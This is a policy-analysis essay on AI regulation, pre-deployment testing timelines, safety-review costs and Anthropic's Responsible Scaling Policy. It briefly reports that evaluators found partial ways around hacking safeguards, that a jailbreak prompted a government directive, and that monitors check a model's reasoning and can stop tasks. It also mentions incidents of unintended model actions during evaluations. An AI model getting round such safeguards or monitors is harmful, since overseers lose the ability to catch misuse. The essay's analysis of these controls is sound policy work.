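Nuclear power plants take so long to build that the rules can change during construction. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US regulators ordered many changes to plants already under construction. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. American reactors completed after the accident typically cost more than twice as much as earlier ones and took more than twice as long to build.

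We can't tell from the American record alone how much of the increase came from changing the rules and how much from what the new ones required. Tearing out finished pipework costs far more than installing the right pipes at the start, but the new rules were also stricter, and the later plants were larger. High interest rates and weak demand for electricity also gave some owners a reason to build slowly.

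In France, a single state-owned utility built long series of nearly identical reactors. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2015), in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, analyzed French and American plants together. Construction was faster when the reactors being built at any one time were more alike, and faster construction lowered costs. Experience with a design also lowered costs, but only when the same firm managed the engineering. This is evidence that repetition by an experienced team helps. Stable rules make such repetition easier but can't guarantee it.

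In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that later nuclear plants of a given design in the United States cost more than the first. More than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers, and safety rules were only part of the reason.

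American regulators later tried to remove the uncertainty by approving standard designs in advance and offering one license for both building and running a plant. The first new reactors finished under this system, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Predictable licensing could not make up for bad management, as builders had started with incomplete engineering plans and the main contractor went bankrupt.

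AI models resemble American reactors more than French ones in this respect, because developers change the design with nearly every generation. Developers can still standardize the tests and the format of the safety report, where experience would be easiest to reuse.

### Published rules for AI

Most AI laws passed so far spell out their requirements, so developers can plan for them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison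 Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

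A published rule can still leave developers unsure what it requires. Meta refused to sign the Code, complaining that it created legal uncertainties and went beyond the Act. Meta had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but the complaint has some basis, because a duty to keep risk "acceptable" may not tell a developer how much risk is allowed.

The White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments, specifies its deadlines more clearly than its content. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what the auditors will check.

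### Discretion in Washington

President Trump's executive order of early June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models and ruled out any licensing requirement. Yet the Commerce Department's export control directive of June 12 cut off public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models until July 1. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action chaotic. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the directive apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak, not a formal testing process.

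Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had requested this. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration cleared a broad release on July 8, 12 days after the limited one. OpenAI formally agreed to the delay, but it did so soon after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

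The framework was supposed to make such decisions more orderly. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that it would set rules for government access to models up to 30 days before release. Officials presented it to selected companies on August 4 but didn't publish it. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) cited people briefed on the meetings who said it covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art." It exempted open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, but officials said at the meeting that they might end the exemption, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

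Companies that had not attended the briefing had even less information. Semafor reported concern in the industry that they might stay out of the voluntary reviews because they didn't know the terms. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed matters that were still unresolved, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported that the government's index describes the framework as seven pages long.

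Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had also told the federal testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports on models. Published reviews could have shown later developers what the government expects, as an informal version of the FDA's guidance. Without them, a company that goes through a review learns something about the standard, but its rivals have to find out for themselves.

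The legal basis for requiring licenses is uncertain too. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require them unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. A developer that receives a request from officials therefore has to guess what they want, what they will do if it refuses and whether a judge would stop them.

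### What the episodes cost and what developers wanted

Customers were already using Anthropic's models when public access stopped for 19 days, and they had to find replacements at once. OpenAI's 12-day delay held up general sales of a model that few people had yet built anything on. A day of withdrawal probably hurts a developer more than a day of delay, because it also gives customers a reason to keep a rival's model ready as a backup.

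Neither delay has a reliable cost estimate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and said the company was working toward general availability as fast as it could, but he gave no figure for the loss. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the government's actions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals, but this was a forecast, published on June 30 before either restriction had ended. Any later estimate of the loss would have to exclude sales that were only postponed.

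Developers have mostly asked for published rules, preferably a single set. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but said it would prefer a federal standard. A month earlier, OpenAI had urged California's governor to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or European rules. Both positions suited the companies, since SB 53 required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, and OpenAI's proposal could have spared it from doing similar paperwork several times.

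Complaints from people who had wanted less regulation deserve more weight because they go against the critics' earlier position. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that parts of an industry that had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach now longed for Biden-style regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration's approach looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than its predecessor's.

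Thierer's two adjectives express separate complaints. The Center for American Progress, which is critical of the administration, says the main requirements in President Biden's 2023 order were small compared with the new program. A company that would prefer the old rules may want them because they were predictable, light, or both.

### Why these cases can't separate uncertainty from strictness

In the American cases, the measures with published terms are also the ones that give officials no power to hold back a model.

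| Measure | What developers could know beforehand | Could officials hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Duties and deadlines | No |
| White House accord | Dates, but not yet the standards | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties and fines, with some disputed wording | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Federal testing framework | Whatever officials told invited companies | Not formally |
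| Directive of June 12 | Nothing | Yes |

A fair test of predictability would compare a published rule with a case-by-case decision that demands the same safeguards from similar models. Comparing SB 53 with the June directive would make unpredictable regulation look far more disruptive, partly because the two differ in their power over releases. SB 53 doesn't require anyone's approval for a release, so it couldn't have caused a 19-day withdrawal even if its terms had been secret. The EU's rules come closest to a predictable regime with power over releases, but the Commission has held that power for only a few months.

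The models weren't similar either. The government acted against Anthropic after the company announced in April that Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Officials are most likely to improvise when a danger surprises them, so case-by-case decisions tend to involve the hardest cases. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Defense Department at the time, and outsiders can't tell how much that influenced the decision.

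A strict published rule might have delayed Mythos for longer than 19 days. If the rule had contained a threshold for hacking ability, Anthropic could have tested the model against it and held back the release until the safeguards were ready. Customers would have waited, perhaps for months, but nobody would have built a business on a model that was then suddenly withdrawn. Avoiding that disruption is the clearest benefit a predictable rule would have had in this case. It is unclear whether the rule would also have shortened the total delay.

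Making a rule predictable does not help a company if the rule itself is bad. In the example of the launch date, a company facing an unpredictable review of 10 or 50 days would be no better off with a published review of 50 days, and worse off with one of 70. Europe's current medical device rules are public, but *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes evidence that slow assessments weaken the incentive to develop devices, partly because they use up patent life. In one economic model it covers, three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13 percent.

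A rule can also be too lenient. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* used differences between American and European device rules to estimate how much testing is worthwhile. American requirements were close to the best balance between risk and access to new products. Europe could have raised the overall economic benefit by 20 percent by requiring more testing before sale, even though companies would have waited longer for approval.

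For AI, the most predictable trigger for a review is the computing power used in training, because a developer knows it before starting. Tech Policy Press points out that computing power is a poor measure of risk. A developer can stay just under the limit, more efficient methods can produce the same abilities with less computing power, and the limit misses post-training that uses little of it. Testing for dangerous abilities is more accurate, but the developer learns the result only after spending most of the money. A rule could use computing power to decide which models need testing and dangerous abilities to decide which need safeguards. The developer would then know before training whether to reserve time for a review, but not what the outcome would be.

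## Time and money spent on safety review at AI developers

A developer that reserves time for a safety review has to guess how long the review will take. Developers rarely publish how long their own staff spend on testing, so most public figures are for external evaluators, outside organizations that usually test a model before release. Spending figures are scarcer. Among the well-documented delays of 2026, only OpenAI's slowdown of its Astra model in August clearly involved a threshold in the company's own protocol.

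### How long evaluators have had

The blogger miclchen collected publicly reported testing periods from developers and evaluators in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model did much of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be slightly off. Every row below comes from that list except the last, which comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These are two versions of one model. Fable is for general use, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted users. The final column converts each period to business days.

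| Model and release date | Evaluator | Reported period | Business days (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | 5 or fewer |
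| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |

Under the European Union's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of these periods is that long. GPT-5's was the closest. METR got access on July 10, 2025, exactly 20 business days before the release on August 7, but it did its evaluation in three weeks, and it is unclear whether its access lasted until the release.

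A short review period does not by itself breach the Code. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, notes that companies that sign it can skip external evaluation if they have already shown a model to be comparably safe, or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

Some developers seem to have allowed more time. The institute reports that the longest continuous access any evaluator had before a release in 2025 was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. Some of these figures are the companies' own survey answers, and a typical evaluator may have had much less time. Many other developers had models tested but didn't publish how long it took, so these figures may not represent the industry.

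The number of days is also a rough measure of how much testing took place. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that evaluators often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on its use. A test that needs 50,000 requests would take ten days under a cap of 5,000 a day and two days under a cap of 25,000, however many people the evaluator employs. A developer could therefore shorten some reviews by giving evaluators more computing power, which may well be cheaper than delaying a release.

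Information from the developer can also replace some testing. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It used its ten days of access for a few extra tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received answers to a similar questionnaire and access to the model's unedited reasoning. A week of review with this kind of information and access may reveal more than three weeks of prompting a model and reading its replies.

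### Testing time and delay

When a developer has other work to finish during a safety test, the test delays the release only if it takes longer than that work, and only by the difference. For example, a test that takes 20 business days adds five days if the developer needs 15 to finish its safeguards, documentation and product, and none if the developer needs 25.

METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before the release. If OpenAI needed all four weeks for other work, METR's evaluation caused no delay. If the model was otherwise ready on July 24, waiting for the rest of the review could have delayed the release by two weeks. OpenAI hasn't published what else it was doing, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

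External testing doesn't necessarily delay a developer's own use of a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI gave its employees broad access to GPT-5 before external testing had finished, so the tests could not have delayed their work with it. xAI told the institute that it had finished external testing before broad internal use, so testing could have delayed its research.

Checking repairs is the hardest part of safety review to overlap with other work, because when an evaluator finds a way around a safeguard, no one can test the fix until the developer has made it. The UK institute ran into this problem with GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own testing confirmed that it had fixed a weakness in its safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI could have avoided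 this only by waiting for another round of tests or by finishing the safeguards earlier.

### Whether reviews set the schedule

Several evaluators have had to fit their work around a release date. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment because designing the necessary experiments would have taken too long, and Anthropic released the model without one.

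Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that UK testers found a partial way around Fable's hacking safeguards within hours and extended it to longer tasks over about two more days. The testers described their results as interim findings from "a compressed testing window" and were still testing when Anthropic released the model on June 9. METR wrote in the same document that a more confident assessment of Mythos 5 would need more time, tests and information.

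Testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Companies give evaluators access voluntarily, so evaluators can't insist on more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed this voluntary arrangement, since evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies.

The published testing periods don't show a steady decline, though. METR had a week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5 six months later, and two weeks with Mythos 5.1. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models did shrink, from eight days to three working days to the compressed window in June. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute then had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

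A tight schedule may not explain why Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing institute. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had paused some external hacking tests after an incident during one of the institute's evaluations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* also describes fears that the decision was protectionist, since similar American organizations got access.

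Frequent releases make a long review harder to fit in. OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, and released Astra 69 days later. A review of 20 business days takes 28 calendar days, or about 40 percent of that interval. The same review would have taken a third of the 84 days between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Release schedules seem to have determined the length of external review at least as often as reviews have determined release dates. This weakens one argument for protocols, that developers have kept up a fast pace despite testing, because they may have done so partly by releasing models before testing was finished. A protocol that guaranteed evaluators 20 business days could cause more delay than past reviews did.

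### The price of testing

In *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, Wilson (2024) estimated that a high-quality set of evaluations before release cost about $235,000. That was 0.12 percent of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, and 0.3 percent of the $78 million for GPT-4. Wilson, a policy analyst who favored mandatory testing, concluded that such testing was too cheap to slow innovation.

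The $235,000 figure is now out of date, partly because tests become too easy for newer models. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had passed the top human performance levels on all but one task in Anthropic's automated suite for AI research ability. The suite could no longer show that a model was below the danger threshold, and Anthropic did not run it for Mythos 5.1. Evaluators therefore have to keep paying for new, harder tests.

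Harder tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a tougher hacking test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company suggested the cheaper method of letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet.

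In a test with 20 such flaws, the flaws alone would cost $1 million to $2 million, four to nine times Wilson's price for a whole set of evaluations. OpenAI built a test of that size for Astra but avoided this expense by using flaws that were already public. Even $2 million would be 0.2 percent of the $1 billion that Wilson expected a training run to cost by 2027. The comparison with training costs still supports Wilson's argument, although the price of a good test has probably risen a lot.

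Human testing adds to the cost of safety review. Anthropic estimated that participants in a public contest to defeat safeguards like Fable 5's had put in about 1,000 hours in total by early June. At an assumed $200 an hour, their work would be worth $200,000, nearly as much as Wilson's full set of evaluations. Contests usually pay for success rather than time, so Anthropic may have spent a very different amount. Microsoft's testing team used more than 70 experts over several weeks to test GPT-5, according to miclchen, who notes that Microsoft is not an independent evaluator because it is OpenAI's largest investor.

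Developers don't always pay for outside evaluations of their models. Google DeepMind pays its external evaluators. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that the group accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it free access to models. A developer's accounts may therefore understate the full cost of testing, and the developer's share of that cost could grow as outside audits become compulsory. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but a price for auditing a frontier developer is hard to find.

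Staff probably cost far more than outside tests. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, 100 of the Anthropic employees who were moving to safety work in late 2026 would cost $50 million a year, more than 200 times Wilson's figure. A company without a protocol would also need some of these people.

### The price of safeguards after release

Running safeguards can cost much more than testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all external requests in which Astra uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Other AI systems check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

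OpenAI called the computing cost of monitoring significant but gave no figure in the overview. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that monitoring added 20 percent to the computing power needed, but doesn't specify which computing costs the percentage applies to. If a developer spent $1 billion a year on monitored requests, a 20 percent increase would be $200 million. Anthropic also pays to run its misuse classifiers on each request.

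If these assumptions are roughly right, monitoring costs hundreds of times as much as the evaluations that Wilson priced. But engineers may be able to make monitoring cheaper, and the savings would be innovation offsets if the cheaper monitor caught the same problems.

Safeguards can also interrupt customers' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to hacking. A user of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may only have to approve the flagged action, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that the task stops in software that calls the model directly. A business that leaves an agent running overnight could lose the whole night to a false alarm.

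OpenAI acknowledged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model's safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. This suggests a tradeoff between delay and quality. OpenAI could have held the model back until it had reduced the false alarms, but it released the model earlier and left customers to deal with the interruptions.

### Delays and their causes

The main delays of 2026 had several different causes, so adding them together would greatly exaggerate what protocols cost.

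| Delay | Length | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some frontier training | Two weeks | Breach of Hugging Face during testing |
| OpenAI held back Astra's release | At most 27 days after the threshold finding | Capability threshold in its protocol |
| OpenAI held back large training runs for later versions of Astra | The main run restarted on August 28 | Security work after the breach, possibly also the threshold |
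| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners | 12 days | Government request |
| Anthropic withdrew Mythos and Fable | 19 days | Government directive |
| Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model | From late November to at least January | Decision by its executives |

The Astra case is the best evidence of a protocol causing a delay. OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold for hacking, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule this out for Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and expanded its testing of safeguards.

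OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before, after a few days of evaluations. That is fast for a decision to slow down a flagship product, and having a written threshold may have helped. The company still needed several more weeks to build and test the safeguards. By September 1, it had decided that Astra did meet the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough, and it released the model on September 3.

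OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the announcement, so the finding delayed the release by at most that long. The actual delay may have been shorter, since Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the planned release date was unclear. If OpenAI had intended to launch on August 20, the delay was 14 days. Some customers waited longer because OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

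The government doesn't seem to have caused the delay of OpenAI's Astra model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

The effects of the Hugging Face breach are harder to separate from those of the threshold. After the breach, OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and had begun tightening its security. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, the threshold finding led to further safeguards soon afterward. The protocol was therefore not the only cause of lost time, even after August 7.

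The delay to GPT-5.6 had a different mix of causes. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes multiple weeks of looking for weaknesses in the safeguards before the limited preview on June 26. That testing may have delayed the preview, and the 12 days between the preview and the general release resulted from the government's request. Measuring the delay from the first safety test to the general release would combine the time spent on testing with the time added by the request.

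An unreleased model has not necessarily been delayed by safety rules. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 mentions two other internal models that the company had no plans to release publicly. A developer may build a model for research, or find that it costs too much to sell.

### What a 28-day delay could cost

Twenty business days of review would delay a release by 28 calendar days if no other work could happen during the review. How much the delay matters depends on what the company loses in that time.

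One possible loss is technical progress. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates the length of tasks that AI models can complete with 50 percent success, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. On mostly software tasks, this length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate, it grows about 19 percent in 28 days (2^(28/110) ≈ 1.19). If the best models could handle 20-hour tasks at the start of the delay, the trend would put them at about 24 hours by the end.

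The developer may be less than 19 percent behind after waiting, because its researchers may be able to keep working with the unreleased model. The 19 percent figure describes an industry-wide trend in test results, not how much more useful the models become. Progress also comes in jumps when companies release new models, so a rival might release nothing in a given four weeks.

Lost sales are easier to put into dollars. OpenAI was earning revenue at a rate of roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). If the new model would add 10 percent, or $5 billion a year, to the revenue of a developer that size, the developer would forgo $5 billion × 28/365, or about $384 million, over 28 days.

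The 10 percent is a guess, and the result changes a great deal with other assumptions.

| Assumption | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|
| All 28 days of added sales are lost | $384 million |
| Other release work fills three of the four weeks | $96 million |
| Half of the added revenue would have gone on running the model | $192 million |
| The sales arrive 28 days later, and money is worth 10 percent a year | $38 million |
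| Customers worth 1 percent of existing revenue also leave for a year | $884 million |

The $384 million figure assumes sales at the full annual rate from the first day, although many customers take weeks to adopt a model. It also excludes harm to people outside the company and the benefits of the review, such as fewer incidents and greater trust among cautious buyers.

Even so, the figure shows why Wilson's comparison can't settle whether testing slows innovation. A $235,000 set of evaluations is negligible next to the price of training, but if it delays the release by 28 days, the lost sales in the basic example are about 1,600 times the price of the tests. A developer's cheapest improvement is probably to start the tests earlier or pay for more testers, even if that doubles the testing budget.

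### What failures in testing cost

A fair estimate must also include the delays that better precautions could prevent. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 happened during OpenAI's safety testing and interrupted the company's research. Besides the two-week pause, OpenAI held back some large training runs for longer while it raised its security requirements. It restarted the main run on August 28 and was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1.

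OpenAI hasn't published what this cost. Under the assumptions in the 28-day example, delaying a release by two weeks would forgo $192 million in sales. The actual loss could be lower because OpenAI continued smaller-scale work, or higher because a pause in training can delay more than one model. Neither the estimate nor OpenAI's actual loss would include Hugging Face's expenses.

Preventing one such pause could offset a good deal of review time. Suppose better precautions add three days to every release, and a day without training costs as much as a day without the new model's sales. The precautions save time overall if they prevent a two-week pause in more than 21 percent of releases, or about one in five. As in the earlier break-even example, the answer depends heavily on a probability nobody can measure well.

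OpenAI concluded from later tests that the safeguards it already used in its public products would have prevented the breach. If so, the missing precaution already existed and would not have taken months to build. But evaluators sometimes need to switch safeguards off to find out what a model can do. A developer may then need a more secure place to run the tests, which adds to the cost of each one.

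Anthropic's incidents affected testing more visibly than releases. After the incident during the UK institute's evaluation, Anthropic tightened containment and monitoring and paused some outside tests. In its August risk report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents. It still released Fable 5.1 on September 1.

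In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Testers who want to see how a model behaves online now have to build imitation websites or use saved copies, which takes work and may give less realistic results. No public figure exists for the extra work, and the change could weaken the evidence about a model rather than delay its release.

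Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, and that public release is no longer the important barrier. Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training. This would give developers more time to fix problems before a release, but a failed test could interrupt training.

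## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a test case

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the longest public record of any safety framework. Since September 2023, the company has published nine versions and a log of changes, and has publicly explained its reasons for the largest changes. The record covers one level of safeguards that Anthropic found practical and higher levels that it decided it could not reach alone.

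### The original rule

The first version of the policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for more capable models, such as those that could help people with modest skills and resources make chemical or biological weapons. It had a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of model weights. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it didn't yet know which safeguards those models would need.

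Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy. In February 2026, he wrote that the policy was meant to work mainly through embarrassment, because a company that has publicly tied a safeguard to safe development will try hard not to be caught without it. He also wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. His account is the most detailed from inside the company, but he has a large stake in it because he led the policy rewrite that he was defending and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

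Anthropic loosened the rule well before it removed the pause. According to the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the October 2024 version replaced a detailed list of ASL-3 measures with a description of the protection required. This is the kind of flexibility Porter recommended. The same version also weakened one trigger. A model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would now prompt further tests and faster preparation, instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards.

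In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger of weapons misuse came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, not from the few employees who might be able to steal one. That argument is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as the company had to meet it.

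### ASL-3 and the falling cost of classifiers

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Its testers could no longer make a strong case that the model was safe enough without them, though they had not shown that it was dangerous.

Classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers were the main new safeguard against misuse. Karnofsky says researchers gave them priority largely because of the policy, and that Anthropic would not have protected its models as well without something like it. Much of the work was coordination, because engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, while other staff had to handle complaints, grant exemptions and make sure partner companies ran the same safeguards. These people had different managers and priorities, so a public goal backed by the company's leaders helped get them working on the same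 thing.

The classifiers then became much cheaper to run. In January 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported a system that added 23.7 percent to the computing cost of running the model and raised the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. They later built an intermediate system that cost about 50 percent more than this one. In January 2026, they reported a system 40 times cheaper than the intermediate one, with a refusal rate of 0.05 percent. Taken together, these figures imply an overhead of about 1 percent:

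23.7% × 1.5 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.9%

Most of the saving came from two-step screening like that in Anthropic's 2024 plan, in which a first check sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. The first check adds little work because it relies partly on signals the model has already computed while writing its answer. To illustrate the saving with invented figures, a classifier that adds 36 percent to the compute for an exchange adds only about 0.7 percent overall if it runs on one exchange in 50.

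The 1 percent estimate is approximate because "about 50 percent" and "40 times" are rounded, and because researchers took the measurements on different systems about a year apart. The same classifier also adds proportionally more overhead to a small model than to a large one, and the overhead rises if more of the traffic looks suspicious. The refusal figures aren't perfectly comparable either, because one is an increase, the other is a rate, and they come from different traffic. But these differences can't easily explain the fall from roughly 3,800 extra refusals per million requests to 500 refusals per million.

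This is a fairly good example of the weak Porter hypothesis, because a rule created a need and engineers found a much cheaper way to meet it. The wish to save money probably explains much of the later improvement, but Porter expected rules to work through that motive. It is harder to tell what Anthropic would have done without the policy. Anthropic notes that some other companies use similar classifiers. They might have followed Anthropic's example, or they and Anthropic might all have responded to the same danger. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, so their behavior doesn't show what a leading developer would have done without such a framework.

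The example does not support the strong hypothesis. If a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models, a 23.7 percent overhead costs $237 million and a 0.9 percent overhead about $9 million. The newer classifiers therefore save about $228 million a year over the older ones. But the developer still pays $9 million a year more than it would with no classifiers, plus the researchers' salaries and the cost of wrongly refused requests. Anthropic may never have paid the higher overhead on all its traffic, in which case it saved less.

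Anthropic says it implemented ASL-3 at "reasonable costs" but doesn't give a total. Any total would have to include the security standard, which Karnofsky has mixed views on. Much of the effort went into limiting how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that a thief could not quickly copy a model's weights. He thinks this was a sensible bet, but he worries that it took attention from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company more secure overall. Schmalensee similarly warns that research done for compliance can displace more valuable research. Karnofsky is also unsure whether the classifiers deserved all the effort they received.

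A safeguard that costs little to run may still not be running everywhere it should. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure in August 2026 that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The classifiers cost so little by then that Anthropic probably wasn't trying to save money. More likely, nobody had made sure they covered this less visible use of the models.

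### Why the higher levels failed

Karnofsky concludes from this history that a public target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. The table applies his distinction to the policy's main targets.

| Target | Karnofsky's view | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that are hard to get around, for a few dangerous subjects | Ambitious and achievable | Anthropic built them and kept improving them |
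| ASL-3 security, without protection from sophisticated insiders | Achievable but not very ambitious | Anthropic added controls, perhaps at the expense of broader security |
| ASL-3 security, including protection from sophisticated insiders | Unrealistic in the time available | Anthropic excluded these insiders in May 2025 |
| Protection from state-backed attackers at higher levels | Out of reach in time without a pause or something close to it | Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026 |

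Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4 and ASL-5, but people in the company generally took them to require protecting the model's weights from state-backed attackers. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the security ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which says that meeting RAND's highest security standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

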